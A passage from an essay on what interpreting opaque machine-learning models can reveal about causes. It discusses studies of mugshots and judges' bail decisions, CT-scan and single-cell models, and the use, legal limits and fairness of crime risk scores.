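One of her examples is a network that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is malignant, so the network can add to their understanding even though its calculations are opaque. There is no comparable evidence to support a network that infers people's sexual orientation from photographs.

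On this view, the main problem with sleep position is that the force has no independent evidence linking it to crime, rather than that the crime model is complex. A one-line rule that added points for sleeping on the back would leave the force just as uncertain.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that Sullivan's claim depends on what "understanding" means. They accept it for a weak kind of understanding, but argue that scientists who want to explain a phenomenon with a network also need to understand the network. A doctor may have good reason to believe that appearance matters and still be unable to say which aspect of a particular mole makes it dangerous.

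Opacity can also make link uncertainty harder to reduce. The force would have no reason to investigate the cameras in its custody cells until someone discovered that the scores depended on sleep data. Researchers can therefore learn which evidence to collect by looking inside a model, even though they have to collect it elsewhere.

Even if outside evidence is what establishes a link, the model could point to one that nobody had thought of investigating, as Ludwig and Mullainathan tried to show.

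### Mugshots and jailing decisions

Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that a released defendant will flee or be re-arrested. Ludwig and Mullainathan studied 51,751 cases dating from 2017 to 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Their models predicted the judge's decision rather than the defendant's behavior.

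One model used the charge, the criminal record, age and sex. The other, a neural network, used only the pixels of the mugshot. A weighted average of the two had an AUC of 0.780, and the network alone had 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the researchers calculated the face's share of the predictive signal as

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%.

Measured by *R*², the proportion of the variation that a model accounts for, the share is 0.03 / 0.11 = 27.3%.

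These figures are shares of only the predictable part of the variation in judges' decisions. The face accounts for about 3% of all the variation. The figures also don't measure what the face adds to the other records, because a mugshot gives clues to age and sex, which the first model already had. Still, judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest face-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. By comparison, the gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points.

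To check whether the network had only rediscovered what psychologists already knew, the researchers had people rate the faces for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, in case people could recognise something they could not describe. The guesses were right 51.4% of the time.

These ratings and guesses, together with age, sex and race, explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. Controlling for them lowered the coefficient relating the network's prediction to the judge's decision only from 0.696 to 0.617. Most of the network's predictive power therefore came from something else in the picture.

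### Naming what the network had detected

The researchers had now replaced one black box, the judge, with another. Highlighting the most important pixels would not have helped much. When they tried this with a network that estimates age, the method highlighted almost the whole face and could not show how the face would have to change to look older.

They altered the faces instead:

1. They trained a generative network on the mugshots to produce realistic artificial ones.
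2. They took an artificial face and changed it in small steps that raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail. They allowed only changes that the generative network could produce, since otherwise the result stopped looking like a face.
3. They showed pairs of these faces to people recruited online, who guessed which one had the higher predicted chance and then learned the answer.
4. The participants described the difference in their own words, and three assistants sorted the descriptions into categories.
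5. Other participants rated the real mugshots for the most common answer, so that the researchers could compare the ratings with the network's predictions and the judges' decisions.

The researchers did not do the naming themselves because they might have read their own ideas into the pictures. They first tried the procedure on age, where they knew the answer, and participants chose the older face 97.8% of the time.

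In one pair altered to change the predicted chance of jailing, that chance rose from 13% to 41%. Participants' accuracy was close to that of random guessing at first, but they were right 67% of the time after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them described how well groomed the person looked.

To find a second feature, the researchers trained a new network on pairs of defendants with similar grooming scores, one jailed and one released, so the network could not use grooming to predict the decision. About 22% of the comments on the new altered faces described a wide or heavy face.

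Judges more often released defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. Jailing rates differed between the top and bottom quarters of defendants by 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 points for heaviness.

The evidence is stronger for heaviness than for grooming. When the researchers put both features and all the known explanations into one analysis, the coefficient for heaviness hardly changed, but the one for grooming fell by about half and just missed the usual 5% significance level. Together, the two features and the known explanations account for only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, up from 22% for the known explanations alone, though some of the remainder may be noise.

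The researchers also tested whether the features were new to people who work with judges. They asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, and race was the only aspect of appearance anyone mentioned. After looking at mugshots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like heaviness.

These staff predicted decisions about as well as the network did, but apparently from different information. The *R*² was 0.0165 for their guesses, 0.0166 for the network and 0.0338 for both together, which is almost exactly the sum of the two. These figures are rough because there were only 360 guesses.

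The researchers set aside 19,009 cases and did not use them until the journal had accepted the article. The main results were similar in those cases, so the results are unlikely to be a coincidence. This does not show that grooming or heaviness causes a judge to release anyone.

### Which claims are causal

Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing a causal effect on judges is beyond the scope of their article, but they report an experiment in which ordinary participants acted as judges. The participants saw a criminal record and a mugshot that the researchers had randomly altered to make the defendant look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy-faced. The participants more often jailed defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced.

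| Claim | Evidence | Is the evidence causal? |
|---|---|---|
| The altered pixels change the network's prediction. | The researchers changed the image and ran the network again. | Yes, for the network |
| Judges release well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. | Ratings of real mugshots, compared with court records | No |
| Looking groomed or heavy makes participants more lenient. | Randomly altered faces | Yes, for participants in an experiment |
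| Looking groomed or heavy makes judges more lenient. | The two previous results combined | Only suggestive |

The experiment has a weakness common to edited inputs, because some faces altered for heaviness also differed slightly in grooming and perhaps in age. The researchers report that the features do not appear to be simple proxies for drug use, mental illness or social status, which rules out some of the more likely common causes.

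The network predicts how judges react to faces, so these findings don't explain crime. Wu and Zhang, by contrast, had tried to tell criminals from other men by their faces. Judges could still be using the face as a clue to risk, and the face-based prediction did correlate with re-arrest among the people they released. The researchers therefore calculated how strong that correlation would have to be to explain the judges' behaviour.

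A one-unit increase in the face-based prediction went with an increase of 0.6963 in the rate of detention. A one-unit increase in predicted re-arrest risk went with an increase of 0.6103. If the face mattered only as a clue to risk, a one-unit increase in the face-based prediction would have to raise the risk by

0.6963 / 0.6103 = 1.141.

The increase among released defendants was only 0.6127. Nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have been re-arrested, but for the overall figure to reach 1.141, the increase among them would have to be 2.880, nearly five times as high.

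Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges make a mistake in how they respond to defendants' faces. Their calculation assumes that judges react equally strongly to risk whether a face or a criminal record suggests it, and faces may also influence whom the police arrest. The conclusion about error is therefore less certain than the finding that faces help to predict judges' decisions.

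### An unnamed pattern in abdominal scans

The mugshot procedure started with one kind of decision and produced two features that people could name. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) searched much more widely. It used existing models to convert abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results into embeddings, and sparse autoencoders to separate these embeddings into 4,285 features. It then tested whether each feature predicted each of 141 diagnoses one to four years after the scan.

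This produced 4,285 × 141 = 604,185 tests, so the Bonferroni correction lowered the significance threshold to about 8 in 100 million. Among 14,652 patients at the first site, 4,463 associations met this threshold, involving 397 features. The researchers then looked for the same associations in patients they had kept out of the search, and found 69.3% of them in another group from the first site and 74.3% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, they found 54.7% of those they tested.

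Many of the associations were already known. For example, a feature for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) predicted liver cancer in all four groups of patients, and each standard deviation increase in the feature multiplied the odds by 1.64 to 2.55. Recovering known associations suggests that the method works, but it does not show that the new ones are true.

Common causes may explain some of the associations. For example, fluid in the abdomen may predict liver cancer because cirrhosis causes both. The researchers adjusted each association for ten other features and for age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol and smoking. At the first site, 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained after adjustment. Some features lost far more of their associations than others.

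| Feature | Diagnoses predicted before adjustment | Diagnoses predicted after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the abdomen | 68 | 14 |
| Low blood-cell counts | 89 | 45 |
| Enlarged spleen | 48 | 30 |
| I87, an uncharacterised pattern around the liver and bile ducts | 96 | 52 |

I87 is the most striking candidate. It predicted diagnoses in all 11 disease groups, and 93 of its 96 associations replicated at the second site. It was more common in patients without a gallbladder, but neither that nor cirrhosis nor a liver transplant fully explained its associations. Holland and colleagues suggest that the scan model may have learned an unrecognised sign of disease throughout the body.

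Nobody can yet say what the sign looks like, so a doctor could not look for it without running the model. I87 therefore does not meet Ludwig and Mullainathan's requirement that people understand a hypothesis. A feature that predicts two-thirds of all the diagnoses might also reflect poor general health that the adjustment missed. The researchers would like to add data on medication and genetic factors, among other information.

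Another imaging feature, I76, was easier to interpret. The researchers looked at the scans and saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel, which radiologists had not consistently mentioned in their reports. I76 predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Earlier research had linked blocked bowels to bacteria escaping from the gut, so this association has some independent support, which I87 lacks.

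Holland and colleagues state that their adjustments do not establish causes. The results changed depending on the rule they used to exclude features that might lie on the path from the candidate to the disease. Diagnosis codes can also appear late, so a feature may detect an illness the patient already has. Two features based on heart tracings may have predicted heart disease because doctors ordered the tracings when they already suspected the disease.

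High LDL cholesterol is a known cause of heart disease, but the search did not find features for abnormal cholesterol among the major predictors. The researchers suggest that this is because many of the patients were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. If so, medical care obscured a real cause in the records, much as it obscured the danger of asthma in the pneumonia model's training data.

To check whether the features added anything to published knowledge, the researchers had an AI agent screen 342,647 papers for known predictors of 21 conditions. Adding ten Glyph features for each condition raised the average AUC on new patients from 0.749 to 0.774. Prediction of dementia did not improve significantly. The gain shows that the features carry extra information about future diagnoses, but the features could be either causes or stable markers.

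### Genes that are active together

Researchers have also looked for biological mechanisms in models such as scGPT and Geneformer, which learn from measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Two genes may be active together because the first switches on the second, or because a third switches on both. Blocking the first gene would affect the second only if the first switches it on.

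*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reviews earlier results in which the attention patterns of two models reflected which genes were active together rather than which regulated which. Simple measures of individual genes predicted the effect of altering a gene better than these patterns did. Sparse autoencoders found more than 107,000 features in the two models, and these grouped into biological pathways, but only 6.2% of transcription factors showed responses specific to the genes they regulate.

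The attention results are weaker evidence than they may appear. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* that attention captures only one step of the computation and need not show what drives a prediction. A model might represent regulation elsewhere. But they also cite benchmarks in which such models did not consistently beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene. These benchmarks test the models' predictions directly, so they do not depend on interpreting attention correctly.

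Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then built an artificial system of 128 genes in which they knew every regulatory link. They trained a version of scGPT first on undisturbed cells and then on cells with one gene altered. The model's predictions were distinct enough to identify the altered gene with 0.962 accuracy, and they captured the main directions of the response. Across all genes, however, its typical error was 0.855, higher than the 0.606 from always predicting the average altered cell. A model can therefore reproduce the most visible effects of an intervention while getting many others wrong.

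The same researchers got better results when the models identified cell types. Attributions highlighted genes that biologists already use as cell-type markers much more often than expected by chance. The models were using meaningful biology for this task, but a gene can identify a cell type without controlling how the cell develops.

Kendiukhov's own experiment was more successful. An automated search rejected dozens of candidate structures before finding one in scGPT that corresponded to the development of blood cells. Kendiukhov turned this structure into a separate algorithm that arranges cells from immature to mature. On cells from new donors, its ordering had an average absolute correlation of 0.439 with the known stages, compared with 0.331 for the next-best method.

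The algorithm is a useful tool, but not a new fact about blood. Part of it learned from a chart of known developmental stages, and the tests compared its results with the same kinds of stages. Kendiukhov checked the structure on other people's cells but did not test it by altering cells in a laboratory. The structure also transferred poorly to a small set of lung data.

### Studying the model and studying the world

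Posner and colleagues conclude from the single-cell results, and from the network that predicted planetary orbits without Newton's law, that interpreting a model teaches researchers about the model rather than the world. They argue that if training did not lead a model to represent the mechanism behind the data, better interpretation will not find it, and they propose that developers build models around reusable mechanisms from the start.

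Their argument fits the distinction between causes of a decision and causes of an outcome. The successful cases are a harder test of it.

Sparse autoencoders have found features in models trained on protein sequences that match binding sites, where other molecules attach, and recurring structural shapes. The models clearly represent something real, but researchers could recognise these features only because biologists had already established by other means that binding sites exist. If a feature had matched nothing already known, somebody would have had to study the protein itself to find out what it represented.

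The mugshot network comes closest to a counterexample. People who studied altered images from the network described a heavy face, and that description helped predict judges' decisions even after the researchers controlled for the network's own prediction. Interpreting the model therefore yielded information about judges that its predictions did not fully contain. But the evidence for this came from new ratings of real faces and from court records.

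Posner and colleagues are therefore right about where the evidence has to come from. Their argument would be too strong if it meant that interpretation cannot contribute to a discovery, but they accept that current models can speed up science by suggesting hypotheses. Whether training models differently would produce better hypotheses is a separate question. The later orbit experiment offers only limited support for that idea. Its redesigned network represented the force much more precisely, but the researchers already knew which force to look for.

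### Assumptions that the data do not supply

Some commentators go further and expect machine learning to make theory unnecessary. In *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025), one scientist says that researchers used to form a hypothesis and then collect data to test it, whereas now the data determine the hypothesis. Several philosophers also accept that machine learning works without theory, but they disagree about the consequences. Some expect it to transform science by providing prediction without explanation, while Mieke Boon concludes that opaque models cannot replace science.

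Andrews rejects the premise they share. Data about past cases support a conclusion about new ones only with further assumptions, as philosophers have recognised since David Hume. Machine learning draws such conclusions, so it needs such assumptions too. Theory, in a broad sense including any prior knowledge or concept of the subject, enters when researchers formulate a problem, collect and select data, and design, train and evaluate a model. Researchers who ignore these assumptions may mistake statistical artefacts for real structure, or their own arbitrary choices for discoveries.

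The mugshot and hospital cases fit this description. Ludwig and Mullainathan chose to include photographs, and they acknowledge that their procedure cannot produce a concept that people do not yet understand, as was once the case with gravity. Holland and colleagues studied only patients who had abdominal scans, which probably made liver and kidney diseases more prominent in their results.

A defender of theory-free science could reply that machine learning still requires less theory than ordinary research. Nobody had to suspect that heavy-faced defendants get more lenient treatment before the network's images suggested it. Andrews denies that such inference can be more or less theory-driven, because it always needs both theory and data, and neither can be quantified. This seems too strong, since a study can rely on many assumptions about courts and photographs without assuming anything about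 the width of faces, and Andrews accepts that some research is more exploratory than other research.

The argument is more convincing as practical advice. Andrews cites a report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute that describes the standard use of machine learning in science as searching for hidden patterns without considering where the data came from. An analyst who treated the crime records this way could find the link between sleep position and arrest, but would have no reason to ask which people had been sleeping on a bench in a police cell.

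## When a prediction without a known cause is enough

The police force might reply that it wanted to know who was likely to commit a crime, not to discover anything about crime itself. A feature can help predict that even if nobody can explain why.

### Sun spots and shoe size

Richard Berk, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, has long defended this position. In The Atlantic's *Misfortune Teller* (2012), he said he would use sun spots, shoe size or wristband size to forecast crime if he could. He later told Trey Popp of the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, "I'm not trying to explain criminal behavior, I'm trying to forecast it."

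Berk built his best-known model for Philadelphia's probation and parole department, which supervised about 50,000 people. Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) presented the project as a high-stakes use of statistical learning in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*. According to Popp, Berk trained the model on the records of 30,000 people and tested it on about 30,000 others, of whom 322 were charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. A standard regression flagged two people and was right about one. Berk's model, which combines the predictions of many decision trees by vote, flagged 1,764 people, of whom 137 faced such charges. It found 43% of the people charged by flagging 6% of the sample, but 92% of its warnings were false alarms.

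In *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement* (2020), Berk bases his defence on a distinction between a model, which he defines as a theory of how the world works, and an algorithm, which he defines as only a way of calculating something. For algorithms, he writes, explanation "takes a distant back seat to prediction". His earlier *Algorithmic criminology* (2013) compares features to longitude and latitude. They locate a person among past cases, and the forecast is the most common outcome in that area. The method works even if nobody knows that one of the coordinates is age.

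Berk also doubts that criminologists have good explanations to offer. He told Popp that researchers had studied neighbourhoods and crime since the 1930s without managing to separate the effects of peer pressure, drugs and guns. Leaving out a feature because nobody can explain it can also make forecasts less accurate. In the original Philadelphia model, leaving out age increased forecasting error by 12%, and leaving out race increased it by about 2%. When people object to his use of home addresses, Berk asks how many more homicides they would accept in exchange for dropping them. He points out that a judge's brain is a black box too, so the fair comparison is with current practice rather than with perfection.

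Much of this is right. If 19% of the people who skip breakfast are re-arrested, a forecast of 19% is accurate for that group whatever the reason. But *Algorithmic criminology* also accepts the usual condition that new cases must arise in the same way as the old ones. Knowing why a feature predicts crime helps an analyst judge when this condition will fail. If sleep position predicts arrest only because of the cameras in custody cells, new cameras could make the forecast inaccurate, and an analyst who knew the reason could warn the police force before it bought them.

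Berk's examples are also easier to defend than diet. The number of sunspots is the same for everyone assessed on a given day, so it could not distinguish one parolee from another. Shoe size varies, but adults can't change it to get a better score, whereas they can change what they eat.

### A contest on withheld data

If accuracy is all that matters, a contest could determine which score a court should use. Legal scholars have proposed that the state withhold some of its records in a "lockbox". Rival developers, including any who work for the defendant, would build algorithms from the remaining records, and the algorithm that predicted best on the lockbox data would win. The state could open the contest to the public and offer a prize.

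The proposal rejects full disclosure because a defendant who saw all the records could search them for a coincidence in his favour. Suppose 30% of the people in the records reoffended, and the defendant has 40 unusual traits, each shared with only five people in the records. If the traits have nothing to do with crime, each trait has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance that none of the five reoffended. He can therefore expect to find about seven traits shared only with people who did not reoffend. An algorithm that treated one of these traits as a sign of low risk would fit the published data slightly better than one that ignored it, and would give him a low score.

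The lockbox only partly solves this problem. A trait may be so rare in the withheld data that adding it barely lowers the measured accuracy of the defendant's algorithm. The proposal is to exclude features that do not improve prediction, or to let a judge accept them only if a plausible theory supports them. Its example is a defendant who badly injured his knee in prison. The records may contain too few such people to learn from, but a judge can see why the injury might make him less likely to reoffend. So even a system designed to reward prediction relies on causal reasoning when there is too little data.

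The withheld records can also have the same faults as the published ones. If judges have usually jailed tall defendants, neither set will contain much evidence about how tall defendants behave after release.

### Drugs with no known mechanism

Doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. The package insert for modafinil, which keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. Chemists made aspirin in 1897, but nobody could explain how it relieved pain until decades later.

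The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses this history to argue for caution. He calls the gap between knowing that something works and knowing why "intellectual debt". He accepts that the debt can be worth taking on, and that it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works. But he worries that machine learning produces unexplained answers in many more fields, and that the debts accumulate.

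One reason is that unexplained systems can interact. Ten drugs form 45 pairs that might react badly together, while 100 drugs form 4,950. Zittrain also describes two online booksellers who set their prices automatically, one at 99.83% of the other's price and the other at 127.059% of the first one's. Both rules were simple and sensible on their own, but together they multiplied both prices by about 1.27 in each round of adjustments, and the cheaper copy of an ordinary biology book reached $1.7 million. If an insurer used the police force's risk score as an input to its own model, an error in the sleep data could spread in a similar way.

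Zittrain proposes keeping a record of where people rely on answers they cannot explain, so that researchers can investigate the riskiest cases first. He also proposes that companies deposit widely used algorithms and their data where academics can study them. His approach is compatible with much of what Berk wants, since it allows people to use a forecast while they look for the explanation.

Comparing risk scores with drugs is misleading in one respect. A randomised trial shows what happens when people take a drug such as modafinil, so doctors know that it causes an improvement even if they don't know how. Testing a risk score on held-out data shows only that people with certain features offend more often, and a feature such as sleep position may not cause crime at all. A risk score is more like a home pregnancy test, which detects pregnancy by a sign that doesn't cause it.

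Researchers can test how officials act on a score the way they test a drug, with a randomized trial. Popp describes such a trial in Philadelphia. In 2007, the department took about 1,600 people whom Berk's model had classified as low-risk and randomly assigned them to normal or lighter supervision. Those under normal supervision saw an officer about once a month, and the others about once every six months. Over the next year, the two groups showed no meaningful difference in reoffending. The department could therefore relax supervision without knowing why the model classified these people as low-risk.

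The trial could have missed a small effect. If about 15% of each group reoffended, the margin of error for the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points. It also provided no evidence about what to do with high-risk people. But the trial is much better evidence for a policy than the model's accuracy alone, and most risk scores have not had a comparable trial.

Berk expects the controversy to fade as algorithms prove reliable. He told The New York Times (2020) that people had learned to trust automatic pilots, which are more reliable than human ones. But engineers understand the physics of flight, and it soon becomes clear when a plane has drifted off course. A court that jails a man because of his score will never learn whether he would have offended if released.

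### Deciding whom to watch

Suppose the force uses the diet-and-sleep score only to decide how closely to supervise people on probation. The Philadelphia department, for example, planned to give each officer up to 400 low-risk cases or about 50 high-risk ones. A stable marker can be enough for this purpose, even if it doesn't cause offending. If people who skip breakfast offend more often, and continue to do so, the force can use that pattern to decide whom to supervise more closely. If the pattern is an artefact of the data, the force will focus on the wrong people.

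The force also has to decide how many false alarms it will accept. Philadelphia's managers first treated missing a future killer as ten times as bad as flagging a harmless person. This put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could supervise, so it lowered the ratio to 2.5 to 1. Knowing what causes crime would not have settled which ratio to choose.

However, watching the people most likely to offend may not reduce crime. Harcourt (2011), in *Minority Report*, argues that even if prediction tools work, using them probably undermines their purpose. In a hypothetical example, a high-risk group commits 200 offences a year and everybody else commits 300. The police move patrols towards the high-risk group, whose offences fall by 5%, to 190. Other people notice fewer officers around, and their offences rise by 10%, to 330. Total offences rise from 500 to 520, even though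 the forecast was correct.

The force therefore needs to know how supervision affects each group, even if it doesn't need to know how diet affects crime. It also needs to watch for changes in its own records. Closer supervision uncovers more offences, so a later model may be trained on arrests that the first model led to. Berk acknowledged to Popp that combining forecasts about people with forecasts about places could count the same police activity twice. The force could check for this by supervising a random sample of people regardless of their scores.

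### Choosing a remedy

A marker is not enough when the police force wants to change the outcome. In the town with insecure housing, for example, free breakfasts did not reduce offending.

Berk, for example, told Popp that he was working with researchers in Norway to forecast, at birth or even earlier, whether a child would commit a crime by the age of 18. The families of high-risk children could then receive help such as parent training, better nutrition and visits from nurses. The forecast could identify these children without explaining why they were at high risk. But evidence that better nutrition would help them has to come from studies of nutrition, such as the prison trials.

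A risk score may not identify the people a programme would help most. Suppose a programme lowers one group's chance of offending from 60% to 58% and another's from 30% to 20%. Offering 100 places to the first group would prevent two people from offending, while offering them to the second would prevent ten. A force that ranked people by risk would give every place to the first group.

*Interventions over Predictions*, by Chelsea Barabas and colleagues, proposes using machine learning to find variables that might matter, rather than to rank people by risk. Researchers would then study those variables with causal methods to learn what drives crime and where an intervention could help. In the paper's example, intensive policing produces both antisocial cognition and re-arrest, so such a study might lead a city to change its policing rather than try to change how its prisoners think.

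This proposal would make better use of the diet finding than a risk score would. But many of the candidate remedies will fail, as omega-3 did in the Australian prison trial. Causal studies are also slow, and a probation department has to decide how to supervise people in the meantime. It could use forecasts to make those decisions.

### Habits that people can change

Now suppose the force publishes its rule, and people with low scores can end their probation early. Anyone who skips breakfast has a reason to start eating it. If skipping breakfast is only a marker of risk, eating it makes nobody safer and makes the score less accurate.

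The earlier example of 10,000 people shows how badly a marker can fail. In that town, the police re-arrest 30% of the poor and 10% of the others, whether or not they eat breakfast. Suppose the 1,200 poor people who skip breakfast start eating it to improve their scores, and no one else changes their habits.

| | Re-arrest rate among people who skip breakfast | Re-arrest rate among people who eat it |
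|---|---|---|
| Before the force publishes the rule | 18.6% | 12.2% |
| After the poor change their habits | 10.0% | 14.8% |

The police still re-arrest 1,400 people, but skipping breakfast now predicts a lower risk. A police force that kept using the old rule would give its highest risk scores to the safer group. Breakfast habits had been a stable marker only because nobody had a reason to change them.

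Keeping the rule secret would protect the marker, but then people could not challenge mistakes in their records or learn how to improve their scores. Using only true causes would not fully solve the problem either, because the model receives grocery purchases rather than diet, and people could buy vegetables and throw them away. A marker is safest in this use when it is hard to change or fake, like shoe size, but then people cannot improve their scores.

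### Punishing people for a forecast

Berk gave Popp the example of two otherwise identical young burglars, one from Mount Airy, where Berk lives, and one from Germantown. Berk said that, based on the data, the one from Germantown is more likely to reoffend. A longer sentence for him might prevent a crime, but it would also punish him for where he lives. US Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in a 2017 ruling, "Our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are."

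Berk replies that judges already sentence people as members of groups. A judge who sees a defendant with three convictions and a drug problem thinks of similar defendants and sentences him accordingly. This is a fair description of how people predict, but it doesn't make all predictors equally acceptable. A conviction is usually for something the defendant chose to do, whereas sleeping on one's back harms nobody.

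If a sentence should reflect only what an offender deserves, a stable marker and a cause are both irrelevant. Even if sleeping on the back made people slightly more violent, a man would not deserve extra years in prison for it. Other theories of punishment allow a judge to consider future crimes, so a marker could be relevant under them. But the judge would need to know how a longer sentence would affect the defendant's behaviour, and a risk score does not provide that information.

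### When a score brings about the crime

A prison sentence based on a forecast can help make the forecast come true. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, call a risk score performative if its predictions about a person's behaviour affect that behaviour. In their hypothetical example, police arrest Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, for a drug offence. Because his risk score is high, the judge rules out probation and sends him to prison for five years. Another prisoner extorts money from him, he joins a gang for protection, and within six months of his release he kills a man for the gang. The forecast was correct, but he might never have killed anyone if the judge had not acted on it.

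This can happen only if the score influences the sentence and prison makes people more likely to offend. As evidence for the second condition, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies that found more reoffending among people who went to prison than among similar people who did not. Those studies may have missed differences between the groups. The two philosophers offer their argument as a proof of concept and do not claim to have identified a real case.

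Khosrowi and van Basshuysen examine the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after seeing his COMPAS scores. The court later said that it would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. They argue that the court should instead have asked whether the sentence would have been the same if the scores had been different. A judge who already thinks a defendant is dangerous may give the same sentence without a score as with a high one, but a low score might change the judge's mind.

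Ordinary tests of accuracy can miss these effects. In another of their examples, judges once believed wrongly that men were more likely to reoffend than women, and jailed them more often. To put invented numbers on this, suppose judges jailed 60% of men and 30% of women, and that 30% of people reoffended after prison compared with 20% of those who avoided it. The reoffending rates would be

men: 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 26%

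women: 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 23%.

A developer who later trained a model on these records would find that men reoffended more often, and would find the same pattern in held-out data. In this simple case, the developer could discover the mistake by comparing men and women who received the same kind of sentence. But real judges would also have jailed people for reasons that nobody wrote down.

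A forecast can also lead people to prevent the outcome it predicts. If someone's high score leads a social worker to find him a home, and he then stays out of trouble, the score will look like an error. A model trained on such records might learn that people like him need no help.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen ask developers to explain how a score affects the courts and people around it, which they call explainability-in-context. They want scores to predict only behaviour that does not depend on the prediction. This would be hard to do from old records, but a court system could learn something about a score's effects by showing scores to randomly chosen judges and comparing the sentences and later offences in their cases with those of other judges. They do not reject risk scores altogether, because a judge's private opinion can also be self-fulfilling and is harder to study.

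### Arbitrary features and repeated rejection

Apart from its consequences, using a feature like sleep position can seem insulting. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have argued that this reaction is usually mistaken, and that the real problem arises when many institutions use the same arbitrary rule. Applied to a lender that rejects people who sleep on their back, their argument runs as follows:

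1. The rule is arbitrary if there is no good reason for it, for example because the model learned a coincidence.
2. Outside special circumstances, an arbitrary rejection does not in itself wrong the applicant, because the lender does not owe every applicant the best possible rule.
3. If many lenders use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, they will tend to reject the same people.
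4. Excluding somebody from a wide range of opportunities is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule cannot provide one.
5. The exclusion is therefore wrong even though a single rejection would not have been.

The third premise matters a lot in practice. If five lenders each reject 30% of applicants for unrelated reasons, only about 0.2% of applicants will be rejected by all five. If the lenders use the same rule, 30% will be. Creel and Hellman suggest introducing some variety or randomness into the decisions so that the same people are not rejected every time, though this would not improve any lender's reasons.

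One objection is that the argument makes it hard to say who is responsible. If the first lender to reject back-sleepers does nothing wrong, it is not obvious why the fifth does, or why the first should change its rule when others copy it. Pollution from cars raises a similar difficulty, since each driver's contribution may be harmless. Regulators usually respond by regulating total pollution, and they could similarly limit how many lenders rely on one algorithm.

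The argument is also less clear for stable markers than for artefacts. A lender has a reason to use a feature that reliably predicts default, even if nobody knows why it does, and would lose money by rejecting it at random, so the rule may not be arbitrary. The second premise is also much weaker for courts and police than for lenders. A defendant cannot take his case to a competing court, and a single decision can put him in prison for years.

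### Intent and causation in court

Many legal claims require proof of what somebody intended or could have foreseen. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued in 2018 that black boxes undermine both tests. If a trading firm tells a network to make money and the network manipulates a market, perhaps nobody intended the manipulation. If nobody could have predicted what the network would do, it is also hard to show that the harm was foreseeable, which courts often require before they hold somebody liable.

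Discrimination law is an example. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Popp that a constitutional challenge to the federal government requires proof of intent to discriminate. If an algorithm picks up variables related to race without anyone intending it, he said, the government is almost immune from such a claim. He added that some other legal claims can rest on discriminatory outcomes.

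Bathaee would have courts apply the usual rules on intent and causation when people supervise a transparent system. If people let an opaque system act on its own, courts would relax those rules so that victims could still win. He prefers this to requiring transparency everywhere or making developers liable for all harm.

His claim that the existing doctrines fail is too broad. A court doesn't need to know how a system reached its decisions to ask whether it was careless to use the system untested. Paired tests can also show that a feature changed a decision, even if the code is secret. The tests cannot show what anybody intended, so his argument is strongest for claims that depend on intent.

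### European rules on forecasts and explanations

The European Union's AI Act restricts some crime forecasts regardless of their accuracy. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or from personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as health, preferences or behaviour. The ban does not cover systems that help people assess whether somebody was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

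A score based only on diet and sleep would very probably be illegal under this rule, even if researchers proved that diet affects crime. The word "solely" makes other cases less certain. A police force might add evidence of earlier offences and argue that its score no longer depended on profiling alone. The Act treats such systems as high-risk, so it regulates them rather than banning them.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the EU's data protection regulation entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough.

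The court suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a paired test, which would identify causes of the decision without requiring the company to show that those features cause people to miss payments. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.
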